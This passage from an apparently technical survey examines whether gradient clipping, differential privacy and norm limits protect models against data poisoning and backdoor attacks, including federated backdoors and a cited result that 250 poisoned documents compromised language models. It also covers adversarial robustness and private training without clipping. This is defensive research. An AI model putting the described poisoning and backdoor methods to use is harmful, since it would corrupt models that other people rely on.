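A small ε means that one example can barely change the probability of any outcome, and δ allows for a small failure of this limit. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this definition into a guarantee against poisoning. They describe the attacker's aim with a cost that is never negative and is zero when the trained model does exactly what the attacker wants. If δ = 0 and the attacker changes k examples, then

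average cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) · average cost on clean data.

The proof changes the examples one at a time. Each change can reduce the average cost by at most a factor of e^ε, so k changes can reduce it by at most a factor of e^(kε). The table shows the smallest number of examples an attacker would have to change.

| ε | To halve the cost | To reduce it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70 | 461 |
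| 0.1 | 7 | 47 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned examples grows, whatever share of the data they make up. In the experiments described in the first section, 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes. If each document counts as one example, the theorem guarantees only that 250 of them cannot reduce the attacker's cost below 8% of its clean value, even with ε = 0.01.

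DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which makes the guarantee even weaker. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001, and the cost on clean data is 1, its maximum, the lower limit on the cost reaches zero at 93 changed examples. With δ = 0, the limit would approach zero but never reach it.

These are upper limits on what an attacker could achieve. Ma and colleagues attacked two other kinds of differentially private training, one adding noise to the objective and the other to the finished model. The attacks did less damage than the theorem allows, but they still succeeded once the attacker could change enough examples.

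### Tests of DP-SGD on poisoned data

Hong and colleagues tested whether DP-SGD could work as a practical defence, including at settings too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. They varied the clipping threshold and the noise separately, so their results show how much clipping contributes.

Clipping helped against random label flips. The team trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats and added mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data. Without a defence, the classifier lost 2.8% of its original accuracy. Clipping each example's gradient at 4 reduced the drop to 1.1%, and adding noise gave no further benefit. This result is consistent with Menon and colleagues' proof, which concerns the worst possible dataset.

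Clipping did not help against a stronger attack that also aimed to lower overall accuracy. With the same amount of poison, the classifier lost 17.8% of its accuracy without a defence and 21.7% with clipping at 2. This attack repeated a few unusual points many times, so their combined effect remained large after clipping. Hong and colleagues consider such data unrealistic.

They also tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make a network misclassify one chosen input while barely changing its overall accuracy. The attacker added poisons while the team retrained a network already trained on clean data. The table shows how often an attack with a single poison succeeded.

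| Task | Network | No defence | Clipping at 0.1 | Accuracy lost through clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | Logistic regression | 46.6% | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 50.0% | 21.0% | 48% |

On CIFAR-10, clipping this tightly made the classifier much less useful. A setting with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave almost the same success rate, 21.2%, and lowered accuracy by only 15% of its original value. On the clothing pictures, clipping at 1 cut the success rate to 1.3% and lowered accuracy by 4% of its original value.

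An attacker with several poisoned examples could overcome clipping, because clipped gradients that point the same way can still add up to a large update, as in the example with 10 bad gradients. On the shopping records, lowering the threshold from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but attacks succeeded more than 94% of the time at every threshold.

Noise did stop most of these attacks, but the loss of accuracy was prohibitive. With a threshold of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attacks' success rate fell to 7.1%, and the model lost 75% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, even though the gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to recent gradient sizes, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

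Using DP-SGD in only one stage of training also helped. When the original network was trained with DP-SGD and then retrained on the shopping records without it, a single poison succeeded 16.7% of the time instead of 46.6%. Attacks with several poisons still always succeeded, but they needed 3.5 poisons on average instead of 1.8.

### Norm limits in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. In each round, the server sends the current weights to a group of devices. Each device trains on its own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server averages these changes. A malicious participant can send any change, including one large enough to dominate the average.

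A norm limit clips each participant's update to a maximum length before averaging. It works like per-example clipping, with a participant in place of an example. With 30 participants and a limit of 3, one participant can move the average by at most 0.1.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested limits on the norm of each participant's update, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. One of the 30 participants in each round was malicious and tried to make the model misread certain people's 7s as 1s. A limit of 3 largely prevented this with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It rarely affected honest participants, since 90% of their updates had norms below 2 in most rounds. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but worked better when the server also added a little noise. Attacks became less effective when fewer than 1% of users were malicious.

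Later studies disagreed about whether norm limits work. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) traced the disagreement to which inputs the attacker targets. They tested attacks designed to stay within the limit, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When the attacker targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, a suitable limit stopped a participant who attacked in a single round. It also stopped one who attacked in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy on the main task.

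Norm limits were much less effective when the attacker targeted rare inputs, such as an unusual way of writing a 7. Honest participants have many examples of common inputs, so their updates correct the damage. Few have examples of the rare ones, so small malicious changes can accumulate without being corrected. With 30 participants and a limit of 1, a malicious participant can move the average by 0.033 in one round, but by up to 10 over 300 rounds. Lycklama and colleagues argue that the problem is hard to remove because a model has to memorise rare examples to handle them correctly.

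Norm limits also seem weaker when there are many attackers. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes tests with eight attackers working independently towards different goals. A limit of 5 had no significant effect on the attacks or on the model's performance on its main task, so it may have been too high to shorten many updates. Adding noise made the attacks less successful but greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

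The right limit is even harder to choose without a central server, when each participant averages its neighbours' updates. According to *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), a single limit fails in this setting because a high one lets malicious updates through and a low one prevents participants from learning properly from their own data. Limits of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for a participant's own update gave better accuracy under attack than ordinary clipping.

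To protect privacy, many federated systems encrypt participants' updates so that the server can access only their sum. The server therefore cannot clip the updates one by one. Lycklama and colleagues built a system, RoFL, that requires each participant to prove cryptographically that its update is within the clipping limit, without revealing the update.

A norm limit controls only an update's length, so a short update in a harmful direction passes unchanged. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare 15 attacks with 17 defences in *SoK* and describe several attacks whose updates closely resemble honest ones. They warn that researchers usually test a defence alone and against few attacks, so success in a single study is weak evidence of general protection.

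### Certified limits on the trained weights

Clipping also makes it possible to calculate how far poisoning could move a network's weights. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this with a method called Abstract Gradient Training. Alongside the ordinary weights, it keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have reached under any permitted poisoning. At each step, the method does the following:

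1. Calculate lower and upper bounds on each example's gradient, for all weights inside the current intervals.
2. Assume that the attacker controls up to n examples in the batch and chooses the worst ones, separately for each weight.
3. Widen the intervals to include every update that could result.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary data, clipping each example's gradient is essential, because a single example could otherwise have an unlimited gradient and make the intervals infinite. Suppose 99 examples each have a gradient of 0.1, and the attacker controls one more, whose gradient is clipped at 1. The average gradient must then lie between 0.089 and 0.109. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step widens the weight's interval by 0.002, so the interval is 2 wide after 1,000 steps. It grows faster in a real network, because the gradients of the clean examples also depend on the uncertain weights.

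After training, the method checks whether a prediction stays the same for all weights inside the intervals. If it does, no permitted poisoning could have changed that prediction. Unlike differential privacy, this certificate needs no random noise, but it applies only to one dataset and training run.

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on scans of the retina. They fine-tuned the last part of a network with batches of 6,000 images, half of them from a class that an attacker might have mislabelled. It took about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of that class, to lower the guaranteed accuracy to what the network had achieved before fine-tuning. The guarantees were weaker when the attacker could change both images and labels without limit.

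The intervals are often too wide to be useful because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, even though the worst poison for one weight is rarely the worst for another. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or shorter training than usual. Larger batches help because the same number of poisoned examples has less influence on the average. The intervals also widen quickly in deep networks and in tasks with many classes.

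On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Abstract Gradient Training never gave better guarantees than an older approach that trained 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combined their predictions by vote. However, Abstract Gradient Training is much faster, typically taking less than twice as long as training one model normally.

In a follow-up, *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) obtain tighter intervals with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can represent a ReLU's on and off states exactly. They also extend the certificates to the removal or replacement of training examples. If a certificate shows that replacing an example could not change a prediction, a system that adds noise to its predictions to protect privacy can add less noise.

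## Does clipping make the trained model less sensitive to its inputs?

Gradient clipping does not by itself make a trained model less sensitive to its inputs, but it can help indirectly by keeping adversarial training stable. One image transformer reached 48.3% robust accuracy with clipping and 10%, the same as guessing, without it. Some models trained with DP-SGD, which combines per-example clipping with noise, are much easier to attack than ordinary models, while others are somewhat harder. The noise and the size of the training steps seem to matter more than the clipping. The link is firmer in the other direction. A network whose layers cannot amplify their inputs has a limited parameter gradient, so it can train privately without clipping.

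### Two gradients at the first layer

As in the earlier comparison with SAM, the first layer's parameter gradient and the input gradient share the factor b, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses this shared factor to bound one kind of gradient by the other. For the loss, if the layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, the bound is

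length of input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · length of the first layer's parameter gradient,

where ‖W₁‖ is the largest singular value of W₁. A small parameter gradient therefore guarantees a small input gradient only if W₁ is not too large and x is not too small.

In the logistic regression example, the right-hand side is (5/1.118) · 0.30 = 1.34, which is exactly the length of the input gradient. If the same inputs are measured in units a hundred times larger, x becomes (0.01, 0.005), and w = (300, −400) gives the same predictions. The parameter gradient then has length 0.003, but the input gradient has length 134. Adding a bias would remove the problem with small inputs, because the gradient with respect to the bias is b itself, but the condition on W₁ would remain.

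Clipping meets neither condition. It shortens only the copy of the gradient that training uses for the update, and does not make the parameter gradient itself small. If we clip at 0.1 in the original example, the model still has a parameter gradient of 0.30 and an input gradient of 1.34. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the input gradient falls to 1.05 without clipping and to 1.24 with it. The clipped model is more sensitive because it has learned less from the step. It is also closer to its decision boundary, at a distance of 0.22 compared with 0.26 for the unclipped model.

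*Inference and Interference* (2023) describes a similar effect in neural networks. After a model had trained normally for 10 epochs, continuing with clipping at 1.0 led to larger parameter gradients than continuing without it. Clipping also slowed learning once the gradients had grown.

### Clipping during adversarial training

Clipping can still be essential for training a robust model. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) took several networks pretrained normally on ImageNet and trained them on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 8/255, with and without clipping the gradient at 1. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

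| Network | Clean, no clipping | Clean, clipping | Robust, no clipping | Robust, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (transformer) | 10.0% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 10.0% | 84.1% | 10.0% | 47.3% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 82.4% | 83.8% | 44.9% | 45.3% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 82.5% | 83.1% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (convolutional) | 86.1% | 86.0% | 51.3% | 51.1% |

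Without clipping, the gradients of the vision transformers exploded at the start of training, and ViT-B and DeiT-S then did no better than guessing, even on clean images. Clipping allowed them to learn, and the adversarial examples made them robust. If clipping itself reduced sensitivity, the convolutional networks should have benefited too, but their robust accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Mo and colleagues consider Swin-B's gain of 0.4 points notable, but they did not report error bars, and a difference that small could be chance.

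Clipping can also prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness in single-step adversarial training. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argue in *ZeroGrad* that large weight updates trigger this loss. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry in the input gradient, so a slight change in the weights can flip the sign of an entry close to zero and abruptly alter the attack. In their experiments, the weights changed sharply in the same epoch that robustness collapsed.

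Clipping was tested as a remedy on CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 8/255 and three random seeds. The table shows the average accuracy and its standard deviation. Robust accuracy was measured under 50-step PGD.

| Clipping threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46.7% ± 0.3 | 35.1% ± 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 45.5% ± 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 78.2% ± 2.1 | 31.1% ± 22.0 |

At a threshold of 0.10, the best run reached 48.5%. Together with the low average and large deviation, this suggests that two runs stayed stable and one lost nearly all its robustness. A threshold of 0.06 prevented this loss but slowed learning. The same kind of training without clipping, but with a shorter attack step, had almost the same robust accuracy (45.1%) and much higher clean accuracy (84.3%). Golgooni and colleagues got better results by changing the attack instead of the weight updates. Their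 ZeroGrad method ignores the smallest 35% of the entries in each input gradient and reached 47.6% robust and 81.6% clean accuracy.

### Attacks on models trained with DP-SGD

DP-SGD provides another test of clipping. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) used it to train a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with a clipping threshold of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.3. The network was 96.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 99.1% after ordinary training. Under 40-step PGD with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, accuracy fell to 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one, widening the gap from 2.6 points to almost 20.

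The private network was also more sensitive to common distortions that weren't designed to fool it, such as blur, fog and rotation. Its average accuracy on distorted digits was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary network. Changing the brightness alone reduced the private network's accuracy to 27.6%.

Tursynbek and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of clipping by varying the threshold while keeping the amount of noise fixed. Lower thresholds made the network less robust. However, a lower threshold also shortens the gradients, which makes the same noise larger relative to them. The test therefore does not show that clipping itself caused the loss of robustness.

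Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, separated the effects of clipping and noise more cleanly by including runs with clipping but no noise. They trained two convolutional networks on the same digits. The table shows the L2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to fool the network on every image. It also shows how often the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions, succeeded within an L2 distance of 1.

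| Training | LeNet: change needed | LeNet: attack success | Custom network: change needed | Custom network: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 27.5% | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| Clipping at 1, no noise | 1.11 | 38.0% | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| Clipping at 10, no noise | 1.12 | 41.2% | 1.38 | 17.0% |
| Clipping at 1, noise multiplier 2 | 1.04 | 36.3% | 1.31 | 22.6% |
| Clipping at 10, noise multiplier 2 | 0.63 | 65.2% | 0.29 | 98.3% |

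Clipping without noise had no consistent effect. It made LeNet somewhat easier and the custom network slightly harder to attack by the first measure. For LeNet, the effect also depended on the size of the attack. Within a distance of 2, the Boundary attack succeeded less often after clipping at 1 (71.3%) than after ordinary training (79.4%).

Combining noise with a high threshold did far more damage. DP-SGD scales its noise to the threshold, so raising C from 1 to 10 multiplies the noise by ten. With a noise multiplier of 2, a batch of 250 and the learning rate of 0.05 used in these experiments, the noise moves each weight by about 0.004 per step at C = 10. Over 12,000 steps, these random moves would add up to about 0.44 per weight if nothing pulled the weights back, compared with 0.044 at C = 1. This noise can enlarge W₁, which loosens the bound on the input gradient.

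### False signs of robustness

Tursynbek and colleagues also found that very high clipping thresholds seemed to make networks more robust to strong FGSM attacks. Boenisch and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. In their custom network, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100% when the threshold was 10 and the noise multiplier was 2 or 3. The Boundary attack was more successful against these networks than against any others they trained with DP-SGD at the standard settings.

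The gradients of the private networks contained more zeros than those of ordinary networks, but the remaining values were much larger. In one layer of the custom network, they ranged from −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training. An attack that follows such gradients gets little useful information, even though the network is very sensitive in places.

Masking could also make a network seem more robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack than it is. Boenisch and colleagues found three settings, with thresholds from 5 to 7, at which this attack needed larger changes to the images than it did against the ordinary network. But in those settings the Boundary attack succeeded on 81% to 95% of images within a distance of 1, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

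*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites this work's rise from 19% to 95% as evidence about membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether an example was in the training data. The figures match the Boundary attack results, so they concern changes to the input, not membership inference.

### Private models that resist attacks

Zhang and Bu (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained only a linear layer on top of a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, and varied the learning rate. The private runs in the table all have the same privacy guarantee (ε = 2) and rescale every example's gradient to length 1. Robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

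| Training | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.002 | 83.4% | 73.4% |
| Private | 0.016 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | 0.125 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Private | 0.5 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 0.063 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 94.2% | 41.8% |

The learning rate mattered much more than privacy, changing the private model's robust accuracy by up to 54 points, while the best private and ordinary models were only 1.4 points apart. The settings that gave the highest clean accuracy were poor for robustness, so a researcher who tuned only for clean accuracy could easily conclude that private training makes models fragile.

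The private model had a clearer advantage against larger attacks of 4/255, where models tuned for robustness reached 68.9% accuracy with private training and 53.6% without it. At 16/255, however, the private model's accuracy fell to 1.2%, compared with 18.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Zhang and Bu also give a theoretical reason why clipping might help. They consider a linear classifier with fixed, equal weights that learns only its intercept, on data in which one class is more spread out than the other. Examples from the more spread-out class have larger gradients on average and pull the boundary towards the most accurate position. Clipping at a low threshold gives every example the same pull, which can leave the boundary in a position that works better under attack.

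If the private intercept is below the most accurate one, the private classifier is provably the most robust of all linear classifiers for some attack size, but the theorem can't be used to choose that size in advance. The robustness comes from a better-placed boundary. The model is no less sensitive to its inputs, because the weights are fixed and a given change in the input changes the score by the same amount wherever the boundary lies.

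### Why the studies disagree

The three groups trained different parts of their networks, used different thresholds and ran different attacks.

| Study | Main experiment | Clipping threshold | Learning rate | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues | Whole network, digits | 1 | 0.05 | Gradient-based |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Whole network, digits | 1 to 10 | 0.05 | Gradient-based and decision-based |
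| Zhang and Bu | Last layer only, CIFAR-10 | Mostly below 1, tuned | Tuned | Gradient-based |

When DP-SGD clips nearly every gradient, both the useful part of the update and the noise are proportional to the learning rate times the clipping threshold C, so raising C has the same effect as raising the learning rate. In Zhang and Bu's experiments with ε = 4 and ε = 8, this product was 0.03 for the most robust models and 0.4 for the models with settings chosen for clean accuracy. At ε = 4, their robust accuracies at 2/255 were 82.5% and 57.8%, respectively. Boenisch and colleagues raised C from 1 to 10 without lowering the learning rate, so the product grew from 0.05 to 0.5. The values are not directly comparable across such different networks, but in both studies the models trained with large, noisy steps were fragile.

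Training only the last layer also makes the problem easier. The private and ordinary models share every earlier layer, including W₁, so private training cannot make those layers more sensitive. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence of how DP-SGD affects sensitivity when it trains a whole network.

Zhang and Bu also trained smaller networks on other data, with mixed results. On greyscale pictures of clothing, with a limit of 8/255, the private network with ε = 2 was 54.6% accurate under attack and the ordinary one 47.2%. On handwritten digits, the private network was less accurate under attack than the ordinary one, at 92.3% compared with 95.3%. The attack on the digits changed each pixel by at most 0.03, less than a third of the smallest PGD limit in Tursynbek and colleagues' tests. On photographs of faces, both kinds of network had almost no accuracy left at 4/255, so their similar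 scores are not evidence of robustness.

Zhang and Bu tested only attacks that use gradients, although Boenisch and colleagues had shown that private training can mask gradients. Masking is a less likely explanation for the CIFAR-10 results, because both models compute their gradients through the same pre-trained network. For the networks trained on images of clothing, a decision-based attack, which doesn't use gradients, would be an important check for masking.

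Theoretical work also suggests that noise and high clipping thresholds can hurt robustness. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) bounds the loss under attack for networks trained with DP-SGD and concludes that the privacy noise can make them more vulnerable. *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022) studies DP-SGD combined with adversarial training. It finds that a higher clipping threshold and larger adversarial perturbations both increase the curvature of the loss, which makes a robust model harder to learn.

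### Private training without clipping

DP-SGD needs clipping because an ordinary network has no known limit on how much one example can contribute to an update. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues instead get a limit from the network's design. They use Lipschitz-constrained networks, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

In logistic regression, the error term p − y is never larger than 1 in magnitude, so the parameter gradient is never longer than the input, whatever the weights are. In a deep network, the gradient b at a layer's output has passed backwards through all the later layers, and the layer's input has passed forwards through all the earlier ones. Both could have grown on the way, so every layer needs a limit.

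The method requires inputs of limited length and a loss whose slope with respect to the scores is limited, as it is for cross-entropy. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Starting from the maximum input length, calculate the greatest length that the values entering each layer can have.
2. Starting from the maximum slope of the loss, work backwards to find the greatest possible length of b at each layer.
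3. Multiply the two limits, along with a constant for the type of layer, to bound that layer's parameter gradient.
4. Average the gradients over the batch, add noise in proportion to the bound and update the weights.
5. Adjust the weights so that each layer again satisfies its constraint.

Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, the slope of the loss is at most 1, and the layers are fully connected without biases. If no layer amplifies its input, each layer's parameter gradient has length at most 1, so the whole gradient of a nine-layer network has length at most √9 = 3. In a 50-layer network where every layer could stretch its input by 10%, the limit for each layer would be 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107, and the noise needed to match it would overwhelm training. If every layer shrank its input by 10%, the limit would be about 0.006, but too little signal would get through for the network to learn much.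 Béthune and colleagues therefore prefer layers that preserve the length of the gradient as it passes backwards.

A network can have a small overall Lipschitz constant and still be sensitive to changes in its weights, so limiting that constant would not be enough for the privacy guarantee. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a = 10 and then by b = 0.1 has an overall constant of 1, but when the input is 1, its output changes by 10 per unit change in b. The guarantee also needs a limit that always holds, so a penalty that only encourages low sensitivity would not be enough.

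Training without per-example clipping is faster and uses less memory, especially with large batches, because the time needed to enforce the constraint doesn't depend on batch size. Béthune and colleagues compared the new method with ordinary DP-SGD on nine tabular datasets at ε = 1. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. DP-SGD did better on six datasets, usually by one percentage point or less, and the new method did better on two. The largest gaps were 7.8 points in favour of DP-SGD and 8.3 in favour of the new method.

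The resulting network also has certified robustness to changes in its input, because its Lipschitz constant is known. The same constraint therefore supports both the robustness and privacy guarantees, although the privacy guarantee still needs noise.

As in ordinary DP-SGD, the noise stays the same while the real gradients shrink during training. Béthune and colleagues suggest clipping the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, which is much smaller than the full parameter gradient, so clipping it takes little time. With two classes and a low enough threshold, this has the same effect as training on a loss that rewards a larger margin. Earlier work had found that this loss gives Lipschitz networks high certified robustness but lower clean accuracy. To limit the drop in accuracy, Béthune and colleagues set the threshold high enough to leave at least 90% of these gradients unchanged.

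This method does not apply to standard transformers because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. *StraightDP* (2026), a method for private training of image-generating transformers, instead limits the length of the vectors passed between layers. This controls the ‖x‖ factor in each layer's parameter gradient without requiring a limit on the whole network's sensitivity. Adding this limit alone improved ordinary private training, and the benefit grew with the amount of noise.
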